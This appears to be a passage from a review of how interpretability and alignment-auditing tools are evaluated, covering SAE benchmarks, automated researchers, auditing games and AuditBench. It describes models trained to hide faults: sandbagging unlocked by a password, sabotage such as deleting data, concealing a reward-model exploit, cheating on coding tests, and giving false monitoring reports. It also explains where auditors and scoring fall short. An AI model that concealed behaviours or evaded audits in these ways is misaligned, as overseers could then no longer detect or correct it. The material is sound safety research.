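Random groups are also a weak control. In GPT-2's name circuit, most published groups contain heads from the same layer or nearby layers. Such heads may be easier to exchange for reasons unrelated to their function, so random groups of neighbouring heads would be a stricter control. The swap test also ignores descriptions, so an agent could group heads correctly but describe their function incorrectly. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept. Researchers could test it further on a network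 built with a known circuit, where the correct grouping wouldn't depend on expert judgment.

### Concepts given in advance and concepts to be discovered

A benchmark can also put a tool at a disadvantage by supplying the concepts that the tool is meant to find. Peng and colleagues contrast the two evaluations that supplied the concepts, where SAEs lost to simpler methods, with studies in which an SAE had to find the concept and did well.

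One of the negative evaluations used 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a tweet is happy. Classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the language model's activity, even when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. Another evaluation used 500 concepts, and four simpler methods detected them better than an SAE did, including asking a language model whether the text contained the concept. The same evaluation tested ways to make a model mention a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Prompting and fine-tuning worked better than increasing the matching SAE feature.

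Peng and colleagues find these results unsurprising. An SAE's features contain no more information than the activity they were computed from, so a classifier that uses the activity directly has an advantage. But someone has to choose a concept and label examples of it before training such a classifier.

In this argument, a concept is "unknown" if the researcher can't identify it as the answer to the question, even if it is familiar. Peng and colleagues are therefore mainly concerned with unlisted findings, not with concepts that people have no words for.

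Their main positive example is hypothesis generation. Researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, selected the features that best predicted how much attention each headline received, and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain topic get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using older text-analysis methods, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful. The ratings may partly reflect what people already believed about headlines, but the significance tests don't.

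The other main example comes from research into how a language model produces its answers. When the model adds 36 and 59, one feature is active for sums of roughly 40 and 50 and another for a final digit of 5, and together they give 95. Few people would have thought to test for this combination. Peng and colleagues also mention a study of human preference data, the ratings companies use to train chatbots. It found that raters often preferred toxic replies and tended to reject those that emphasised environmental sustainability.

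An unreliable feature is less of a problem for discovery than for detection. A feature that misses half of the headlines about protests is a poor protest detector, but it can still lead researchers to suspect that protests matter. They can then label the headlines themselves and test the idea without the SAE. A discovery tool's usefulness therefore depends on how many true ideas it gives researchers that they probably wouldn't have had otherwise, and on how much work it takes to reject the false ones.

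Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the most important problems may involve known concepts, in which case success at discovery wouldn't justify much SAE research. They also acknowledge that better SAEs may become competitive on known concepts, and some recent results suggest this. But the most direct evidence against their position would be a simpler method that discovers unknown concepts as well as SAEs do.

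### Comparisons on open-ended discovery

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, report results that favour SAEs. They passed texts through a Llama model and recorded which of about 61,500 labelled SAE features were active in each one. To compare two collections of text, they looked for features that were common in one and rare in the other. When they compared replies from ten chatbots, they found, for example, that Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities in a question more often than the others. Language models that read and summarised the replies found smaller differences than the SAE method and cost two to eight times as much.

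Jiang and colleagues also searched for concepts that unexpectedly occur together. They measured how strongly two features i and j are associated with

NPMI = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / (−log p(i, j)),

where p is the share of texts in which a feature, or both features, are active. If ten of 1,000 texts are in Croatian, 20 contain many emojis and all ten Croatian texts are among those 20, the result is 0.85, close to the maximum of 1. The researchers then discarded pairs whose labels had similar meanings, such as "dog" and "pet". This filter removes the most obvious connections, which an agreement score would favour.

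The researchers tested the SAE method by adding a few artificial texts to 990 ordinary ones, including slang explanations of baseball rules and Croatian texts full of emojis. The method recovered the planted associations. A language model that read the same collection found some of them, but its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts.

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage for SAEs. They adapted the SAE method, improved the language-model method, and used both to look for differences between pairs of models that had answered the same 1,000 real user prompts. The methods produced claims such as "model A uses more tables", which a language model checked on 500 new prompts.

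The paper separates how often a claimed behaviour appears from how reliably it identifies the right model. Earlier comparisons combined the two into a single difference in frequency. A behaviour that appears in 10% of cases, always in the model named, produces a difference of 10 percentage points. A behaviour that applies to every case but identifies the right model only 55% of the time produces the same difference (55 − 45).

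The methods did about equally well on both measures, and language models rated their claims as similarly interesting. The SAE tended to report details, such as more vertical bars and hyphens, where the language model reported that the text had more tables. In one pair of models, Kempf and colleagues had trained one on risky financial advice. Both methods found the harmful advice, but only the language model reported that this model's average reply had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

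In another pair, one model had learned to assume that its user was a woman, but neither method found this. The researchers later discovered that the model had never expressed the assumption in its replies to these prompts, so no tool that read only the replies could have found it. They knew about the failure only because the behaviour was planted and, as with the interpretability scores of SAEs, what a tool misses doesn't lower its score.

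The two papers conflict less than they appear to. Jiang and colleagues found the clearest advantage for the SAE when comparing one model with many others, while Kempf and colleagues compared only pairs and used a stronger language-model method. Both papers used the SAE to analyse finished text rather than the internals of the model under investigation, so they provide little evidence about whether SAEs can reveal something that a model never expresses.

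Peng and colleagues are right that tests on known concepts can't measure discovery. Their stronger claim, that SAEs are especially good at discovery, now looks less certain, because language models can also propose ideas without being given a list and will probably get better at it.

A tool that can propose thousands of findings also needs a way to choose between them. If researchers test 10,000 concepts at the usual 5% significance level and none of them makes a difference, they can expect about 500 false discoveries. In *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, Carlson (2025) developed a method for economics that limits the probability of k or more false discoveries, where the researcher chooses k. The method tests all the SAE features first and labels only those that pass, so nobody can reject a feature at that stage because its label sounds unlikely. When Carlson applied it to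 data from three published economics papers, it reproduced some of the known findings, refined others and added new ones. These replications are more convincing than Claude's account of the name circuit, because a test that compares feature frequencies can't reproduce a finding from a memorized paper.

### Automated researchers and published methods

Automated researchers may also stay close to published work when they decide what to try. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 train small models to behave better. For each of ten problems, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested them on public benchmarks and shared the results.

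The agents proposed 1,601 methods and, according to Anthropic's summary, mostly "converged on methods favored in the research literature". On sycophancy, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique based on a 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones.

The set-up partly caused this, because every run began with a literature review that all the agents could read. On two problems, the agents did switch to a different kind of training when it began to score better. Despite the convergence, the top-scoring method for each of the ten problems also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

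Giving the agents more varied starting points made little difference. In one experiment on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues gave each of the five agents a different idea from a human researcher. They measured the variety of recent proposals by entropy, which would be 3 bits if the agents used all eight families of methods equally. Variety began at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 when the agents shared one idea, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 proposals. In the second half of the runs, variety was around 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy if 10 of 11 proposals came from the same family.

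The researchers also tried letting an agent train a model only if a language model rated the agent's proposal surprising enough. On the benchmarks, the best of these unusual methods did at least as well as the best ordinary ones. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the unusual method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. A novelty filter can therefore move the search away from familiar ideas, but researchers still need an independent test to find out which new ideas are good.

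These agents were looking for ways to fix known problems, not for problems that nobody had noticed, so their habits may not carry over to auditing. Chen and colleagues identify unknown and rare failures as a weakness of the approach, because without a benchmark the agents have no score to improve. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that automated researchers could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments on research tasks whose results are hard to check, even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone.

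## Auditing games with language models

In an auditing game, someone hides a failure in a model and auditors search for it without knowing what it is. The search can be scored because the person who hid the failure knows the answer. Planted defects in image classifiers work the same way, except that auditors can question a language model, and its answers may conceal the truth.

In an auditing game, a red team trains a behaviour into a model and confirms that the model shows it. The auditors, or blue team, receive the model without being told what the behaviour is. They investigate for a limited time with a fixed set of tools, which may include chat, access to the model's internal activity and a search engine for its training data. A referee then compares their report with the planted behaviour. If the auditors are AI agents, the referee is usually a language model too.

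Anthropic ran the first such game with human teams in 2025. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes the target as a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips, that all came from one hidden motivation. Anthropic had trained the model on invented documents about reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The documents listed 52 kinds of answer that reward models supposedly overrate. Further training taught the model to produce 47 of them and conceal why. To win, auditors had to discover that the model was exploiting these supposed flaws in reward models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams succeeded. The result covers only one model and four teams, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer.

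### Agents in place of human auditors

AI agents can replay a game as often as researchers like, since each run starts with no memory of the last. In July 2025, Anthropic published results for an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

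Pooling works only if somebody recognises the correct answer among the wrong ones. If each run independently has a 13% chance of success, ten runs have a 75% chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.87¹⁰). But most of the ten runs will produce other answers, so a summary that keeps only the most common findings will probably leave out the correct one.

Another of Anthropic's agents held hundreds of conversations with a model, looking for anything concerning. It found seven of ten planted behaviours but also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, the agent had trouble with subtle behaviours, such as self-promotion, and with those that are hard to provoke, such as cheating on programming tests.

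Anthropic developed its investigating agent on the same game it used for testing, so the success rates may not be representative. It also cautions that planted behaviours may differ from those that arise in real models. The agents sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways a person wouldn't, so a tool that helps an agent may not help a human auditor.

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replayed the game with agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it lacked knowledge of the original experiment. Agents that used the researchers' activity-to-text tool could find the hidden cause without seeing any training data, which earlier agents had depended on. SAEs didn't reliably help, because they showed individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. The text tool had an advantage because it began as a copy of the audited model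 and so had indirectly learned from the same invented documents.

The agents' expectations also affected the results. The invented documents were in the pretraining data, the text a model is trained on before it learns to act as an assistant. Agents that could search only this data did better than agents that could also search the data from later training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the agents strongly expected misbehaviour to come from later training and so mostly searched that data when they could.

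The grading instructions from the 2025 experiment also needed correcting, because they gave too little credit to reports that established the hidden cause from the model's internal activity instead of its training data. The researchers revised the instructions until the grader agreed with their own judgement of 22 reports.

### AuditBench

Testing a tool on a single model can't show whether it works in general. AuditBench, released in February 2026, has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Each behaviour appears in four models because Sheshadri and colleagues combined two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess.

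They planted the behaviour with either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents that described it. To prevent confessions, they trained some models to imitate answers that revealed nothing. They trained the others with KTO, a method that also penalises revealing answers, and these models confessed less often.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. It could always chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten predictions, and a language model decided whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each target with each tool, so every success rate below is based on 896 runs.

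| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Ready-made transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the usual chat format. Prefilling means writing the start of the target's answer for it. The helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Without this helper, these tools did no better than chat alone.

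The success of the best tool, text completion with a helper, depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. It succeeded 87% and 83% of the time on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own fault may well reproduce parts of them when it continues a text, but real faults rarely come with such documents. On the hardest group, which combined conversations with KTO, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

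The ready-made transcripts came from Petri, an automated testing tool. Anthropic explains that researchers write short instructions for scenarios they want to test, and an agent expands each one into a conversation with the target model. Sheshadri and colleagues used 106 standard scenarios and kept the 50 transcripts per model that a judge rated most concerning or bizarre. Many of the scenarios give the model a chance to commit serious sabotage, which has little to do with most of the planted behaviours.

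These transcripts helped agents identify some behaviours but made others harder to identify. In 41 of 64 runs, agents identified models that defer to mistaken users, up from 17 with chat alone. For models that withhold information to protect animals, the number fell from 60 to 37. Agents that had read the transcript summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of these runs, they tested ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. The list of scenarios narrowed the agents' search, although they were free to look elsewhere. Anthropic had already warned that its first set of 111 scenarios was too small to explore many unusual behaviours.

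### The gap between tool and agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigating agent. In one test, a judge who knew the planted behaviour decided whether each piece of a tool's output was strong evidence for it. Tools that did well in such tests didn't always help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. This is partly because evidence is much easier to recognise for someone who knows the answer, as it was for users who knew about a planted tag in an image classifier.

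One model had learned to express scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The auditing agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The SAE showed active features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy and compared the answers with the model's views on regulation in other fields.

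This is one example from 672 combinations of model and tool, and SAEs gave little benefit on average. Other tools did better on the same model. Text completion and prefilling each succeeded in 15 runs when a helper wrote the prompts. But the example shows how an SAE can suggest a topic that an auditor wouldn't otherwise have raised.

In other cases, the agent had good evidence but misread it. One model became drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but agents mistook this planted behaviour for sycophancy. Few auditors would think to look for growing enthusiasm, while sycophancy is one of the best-known problems with chatbots.

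Another model wrote programs that passed a set of tests without solving the problem. The SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems. These indicated the right topic, but the agent still had to think of a specific hypothesis. It asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for this kind of cheating.

Agents also neglected useful tools. They never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often tried a good tool only five to ten times before returning to ordinary conversation. Other tools misled them. Steering a model towards honesty often made it claim faults it didn't have, and the agents wasted time investigating them.

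More capable agents may narrow this gap. Until they do, a developer who tests only a tool's output could overestimate how much the tool will help, and one who tests only an agent's success could reject a tool that surfaces good evidence.

### What the scoring rewards

An AuditBench agent wins if any of its ten predictions is right, and there is no penalty for wrong ones. If each winning run contains one correct prediction, a success rate of 58% means that only about 6% of all predictions are correct. For a real model, a developer would have to check all ten predictions without knowing whether any of them was true.

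Prior knowledge also helps under this rule. An agent that knew the 14 behaviours could list ten of them without speaking to the model and win 71% of the time (10/14), which would beat every tool in the table. There is no sign that the agents did this, but the list is public, so future models may learn it in training, as Claude had learned the published analysis of GPT-2's name circuit.

A tool with many false alarms can therefore rank first. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of additional weights on hundreds of models with planted behaviours. Adding these weights to a new model makes it describe its own unusual behaviour. Agents with this tool succeeded on 59% of AuditBench runs, and agents with the next-best method in the same comparison succeeded on 53%. The revised AuditBench paper reports 58.0% for its best tool, so the lead may be smaller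 than this comparison suggests.

Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the tool has a high false positive rate, tending to report the behaviours it learned from even in models that lack them. They measured this for one such behaviour, sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities. The tool reported sandbagging in 33.0% of responses from two models that did it and in 15.8% of responses from AuditBench models that didn't. The likelihood ratio is about 2.1, so if one model in ten sandbagged, a single such response would raise the probability that a model was sandbagging from 10% to only 19%. AuditBench's scoring doesn't penalise false positives.

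Predictions must also be specific. *Distill to Detect* (2026) used the AuditBench agent to look for planted preferences, such as for owls or Fanta. The agent knew to look for a preference but not which one. A report that the model "seems biased" counted as a failure. Without such a rule, agents could succeed with vague statements that fit almost any model. But the rule also gives an agent that has noticed something real but can't yet describe it the same score as one that has noticed nothing.

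A true report of a behaviour that nobody planted also gets no credit, and AuditBench accidentally produced an example. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 of the agents' transcripts for unplanned behaviour, and found that some models didn't stop at the end of their answer but went on to write the user's next message. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts, nearly all of them from models trained with KTO.

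The cause was an error in the training data. On average, 11.2% of the KTO examples had taught the model to produce a user's message instead of an assistant's answer. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. In a targeted test of the worst-affected model, the share of responses with the fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

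Nobody had expected this defect, but it was real, and the researchers could trace its cause. An agent that reported it during the game would have used one of its ten predictions and gained nothing. The later scan found the defect because it looked for anything other than the planted behaviour. The scan also flagged other oddities, but these reappeared in less than 1% of about 17,000 repeated samples, so the researchers thought they were probably due to chance.

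Auditing games also can't test for faults that people have no concepts for, because the red team has to describe a behaviour before planting it.

Researchers can partly avoid this limit by planting a cause and leaving some of its effects to develop without direct training. In the original game, five of the 52 supposed preferences were described to the model in documents but never directly trained. Shenoy and colleagues' tool revealed 16 of the 52 in a reconstruction of that model, including one that nobody had directly trained, but it never revealed the motive behind them. The researchers had still written the list of possible effects themselves.

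### Audits that include sound models

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so an agent never has to decide whether a model is sound. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) required this decision in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, which tested the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and included two benign models. They did not train the saboteurs to hide what they did.

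An automated agent first tested the models in about 700 scenarios. A human auditor then had two hours to examine the results and classified all five models correctly, which random guessing would achieve one time in 32. The auditor put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models.

The benign models also behaved suspiciously. One gave a clearly false report when it was supposed to be monitoring another system. The auditor looked for other clear examples of sabotage but couldn't substantiate any. In a game without benign models, auditors could have taken the false report as proof and stopped looking.

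Without the human auditor, the automated agent would have caught only one saboteur. Its summaries of individual conversations nearly always flagged the sabotage, but the agent lost this information when it combined thousands of conversations into an overall report. The average scores of the other two saboteurs were no higher than those of the benign models, which also misbehaved in various ways. The human found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. A score for "bizarre" behaviour was especially useful, and an agent can assign it without knowing what kind of fault to expect.

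This game involved one auditor and five models, and the auditor knew to look for sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues expect that subtle underperformance, which can look like honest mistakes, would be much harder to catch.

A game at the UK AI Security Institute shows how much harder an audit can become when the red team tries to win. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, two of which the red team had trained to do worse on some tests, by imitating a weaker model, unless the prompt contained a password. The red team could also give any of the five a harmless oddity, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

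To win, the blue team had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to each guilty model and no more than 50% to each benign one. It also had to support its accusations with evidence the referee could follow. The team spent 160 person-hours on the first phase. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

| | Sabotage audit | Sandbagging, phase 1 | Sandbagging, phase 2 |
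|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty models | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Benign models | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Red team tried to hide the fault | No | Yes | Yes |
| Models classified correctly | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers but accused all three benign models. If only the sandbaggers had counted, it would have scored one out of two. Under the actual rule, which counted all five models, it scored one out of five. It would have scored two out of five by accusing every model.

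The blue team made these mistakes partly because it took real but harmless oddities in the benign models as signs of the fault it was looking for. For example, a report that a model overuses double negatives would be correct in an open-ended audit, but here it became a false alarm because the auditors treated it as evidence of sandbagging.

Training gave the clearest evidence. When the blue team trained a sandbagger on a single correct answer to a test question, the model's full performance returned. But the same training sometimes improved benign models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that they can't estimate how often each method works from one blue team and ten models, including those from a practice game.

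### The case for planting behaviours

The main argument for auditing games is that the alternatives are worse. When researchers audit a real model, they can't tell what they missed, because nobody has a full list of the model's faults. In a game, the red team knows at least one fault, so researchers can check whether auditors miss it. With automated auditors, they can also repeat the same investigation many times with and without a tool. Human experts are too scarce for this, differ in skill, and can play each game only once.

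In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) proposes that researchers judge auditing tools by how much they improve agents' success in auditing games on a standard set of models. Marks argues that the field has no agreed way to tell which research is working, and that new researchers don't know what to work on.

In reply to this proposal, Richard Ngo argues that bad measures are worse than none because they draw people towards a proxy, and that the most important scientific advances are the hardest to specify as problems beforehand. Marks agrees that bad measures do harm but thinks this one could be good if researchers develop it properly. Ryan Greenblatt worries that the planted models differ too much from dangerous ones. Current models are poor at hiding secret aims, so simply questioning them may work far better in a game than it would against a more capable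 model.

Fabien Roger thinks the important part is building good test models, because a given method will often succeed on a given model either nearly always or almost never. AuditBench provides some support for this. One of its test behaviours was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Agents with chat alone rarely found it, but a tool that had the target write the user's messages revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two models, because the target began to impersonate Anthropic researchers. An average over many behaviours can hide such a result. Good test models also take a lot of work to build. Marks estimates that the one in the original game took 8–12 months of full-time work, though a similar one might now take 1.5–3 months.

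Ngo's objection is strongest when the aim is to find something unexpected. If developers select tools by their AuditBench score, they will favour tools that find the kinds of planted behaviour on its list, but the score doesn't measure whether those tools also find other kinds. The games are still worth running, because a tool that can't find a known fault under favourable conditions is unlikely to find an unknown one.

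The ground truth also needs checking, because if an agent fails on a model that hardly shows its planted behaviour, the fault may not lie with the agent or its tools. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used preregistered criteria to select seven AuditBench models by how clearly each showed its planted behaviour compared with Qwen3-14B, the model it was trained from.

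Kane and colleagues propose a test that relies on controls. They train a model on examples of a suspected behaviour but allow only a small fraction p of its adjustable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should learn to show it everywhere more easily than one that doesn't. They measure

R = (behaviour score after training a fraction p of the weights) / (behaviour score after training all of them),

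and compare the result with other models, or with other behaviours in the same model.

They also tried the method on behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found unusual prompts that made the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit. An auditor who uses it doesn't need to know what triggers a behaviour, but must already suspect the behaviour to write the examples.

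## Surprising findings in real systems and how they were confirmed

Auditing games test tools on deliberately designed faults, so findings can be checked against an answer key. People need another way to confirm the unintended faults that real systems also develop. Well-documented cases range from a medical project in the 1990s to chatbots released in 2026. In each case, it matters what people expected, what first revealed the surprise, how they checked it, and whether an agreement score would have favoured or penalised the tool that found it.

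### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project still rejected the networks.

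Another system in the project learned rules that people could read, including one that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia, although doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana's account of the project, the team asked the doctors about the rule at its next meeting. The doctors thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. Patients with asthma and pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that fewer of them died.

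Some invented figures show how this misleads a model. Suppose 11% of all pneumonia patients die, but 20% of those with asthma die if treated at home and 5% die if treated in intensive care. If 95% of the patients with asthma go to intensive care, about 6% of them die overall, and a model learns that asthma roughly halves the risk of death. A hospital that relied on the model to send these patients home would raise their risk from about 6% to 20%.

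The readable system clearly contained the asthma rule. Logistic regression learned the same pattern, and Caruana and colleagues were certain that the neural networks had too, although nobody could read it there. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, but they rejected the networks because there might be other dangerous patterns that nobody had seen, such as a lower predicted risk for pregnant women because they had also received aggressive treatment.

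Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on 14,199 patients. It has the form

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where g is a fixed transformation, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than a random forest's 0.846. It again showed that asthma lowered the risk, and it showed the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but wanted to investigate before they edited the model.

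Whether a surprising finding of this kind is a defect depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the same model would suit a health insurer but needs repair before it guides treatment. The insurer wants to know what happens to patients under existing care, while the hospital is deciding whether to change that care.

A score that compared the direction of each effect with doctors' expectations would have penalised the readable model. A score that compared only rankings of importance, like the one Min and colleagues used for wine, might have rewarded it without revealing the problem, since doctors would also rank asthma as important. The team avoided discarding the finding by asking the doctors why the rule might be true, rather than whether it looked right.

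### The horse classifier

PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, was a standard test for image classifiers for years before anyone noticed that about a fifth of its horse pictures had a source tag in or near the lower left corner. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) describe in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* how attribution maps showed that a classifier relied on the tag. The fault is almost the same as the one in the engineer's X-ray classifier, except that nobody had planted it.

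They made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through a model and divides its output among the pixels, so that

R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x),

where Rₚ is the score of pixel p and f(x) is the output. They compared a Fisher vector classifier, an older design based on statistics of small image patches, with a neural network. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks pictures that contain an object above those that don't.

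| Object | Fisher vector, average precision | Neural network, average precision | What the Fisher vector classifier relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.5% | 81.6% | Source tag, hurdles and other surroundings |
| Boat | 70.9% | 77.2% | Water |
| Aeroplane | 79.1% | 88.1% | The aeroplane, supported by the sky |
| All 20 classes | 60.0% | 72.1% | |

The precision scores for horses did not reveal a problem. But when both classifiers received a picture with the tag, the map for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted the corner, while the network's map highlighted the horse and rider. After the researchers edited out the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier identified a horse.

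Attribution maps did poorly in many of the controlled tests, but several things helped them here. The tag was small and usually in the same area, which suits a tool that highlights locations. It was also common enough to appear in a casual inspection, since ten random horse pictures would include at least one tag 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The second classifier served as a control. Its map of the same picture didn't highlight the tag, which made it unlikely that LRP was just responding to the tag's edges. Editing the pictures then tested the suspicion without relying on the maps. An auditor with one classifier and no tagged image would have had none of these advantages.

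Lapuschkin and colleagues also introduced SpRAy, the method that groups similar attribution maps. For horses, it separated maps that highlighted the horse and rider, the hurdles, and the tag in portrait and landscape pictures. The researchers already knew about the tag, so this was mainly a check on the method. A stronger result was that the neural network, which had looked sound on horses, used a shortcut for aeroplanes. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of the pictures. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. People had inspected maps for all 20 classes without noticing this. The researchers confirmed the finding by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

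An agreement score would have penalised LRP for exposing the Fisher vector classifier. The collection includes boxes drawn around each object, and Lapuschkin and colleagues used them to calculate

μ = (average positive pixel score outside the box) / (average positive pixel score inside the box).

They treated a high μ as a sign that the classifier relied on an object's surroundings. If they had used μ to measure the tool's quality instead, they would have concluded that LRP worked well on the network and badly on the Fisher vector classifier.

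### Conversations without a task

AI developers publish system cards, which report how they tested a model before release. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 describes a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a pattern that a system tends to reach from many starting points.

A researcher let instances of Claude talk to each other with very open-ended instructions, then sorted the conversations by topic and mood. The researcher recalls in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that basically all of them moved quickly to consciousness and philosophy, then to spirals of gratitude, and finally to something like spiritual bliss. The system card, which Nautilus quotes, calls the pattern "remarkably strong and unexpected" and reports that nobody had intentionally trained it. In one set of conversations of about seven turns, the models discussed consciousness and thanked each other but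 typically finished before the blissful stage, so a test that used only short conversations would probably have missed that stage.

The main confirmation came from repeating the experiment. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* describes a later experiment in which seven Claude models each had 200 conversations of 30 turns, started from differently worded instructions. Consciousness was the most common main topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72%) and Opus 4 (about 35%). For Opus 4.6 it was performativity (46%), and for Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself (50%). These differences suggest that the set-up alone did not cause the pattern, since it should then have led all the models to the same topic.

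The 35% for Opus 4 looks low compared with what the researcher recalled, but a conversation can touch on consciousness and still have a different main topic. The experiments established a pattern in what the models write, but not its cause or whether the models experience anything.

Nobody had predicted where these conversations would lead, so an agreement score would have had no prediction to compare them with. A checklist of known concerns might have shown no problem. The researcher found the pattern by sorting the conversations by content and then reading them.

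### Replies in Russian

Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated the cause with their activity-to-text tool during the pre-release audit. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. One prompt contained an obvious possible trigger, the word "vodka", but the descriptions already mentioned Russian at earlier points in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

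They then counted references to languages in the descriptions of five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. References to the language of the eventual reply appeared well before the reply, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. They later found such examples in the training data. This is good evidence for the tool because its output led to a specific prediction about data it hadn't seen during the investigation. Retraining the model without those examples would be a stronger test.

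A simple accuracy check could have rejected the finding. The prompt was in English, so someone comparing the descriptions with it would probably have marked "native Russian speaker" as a confabulation. Such suspicion is often justified, because the tool makes false claims about the text at a substantial rate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to broad themes than to details, and to claims that recur across neighbouring words. They tested this rule on claims about the text that they could verify, and true claims did recur more often than false ones. A reader using the rule can accept an unexpected theme and still have a reason to distrust an invented quotation.

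They also give more weight to unprompted descriptions. If they had asked a question-answering tool whether the model thought the user was Russian, the tool could have guessed a plausible answer. They find it hard to imagine what question would have led them to the same observation.

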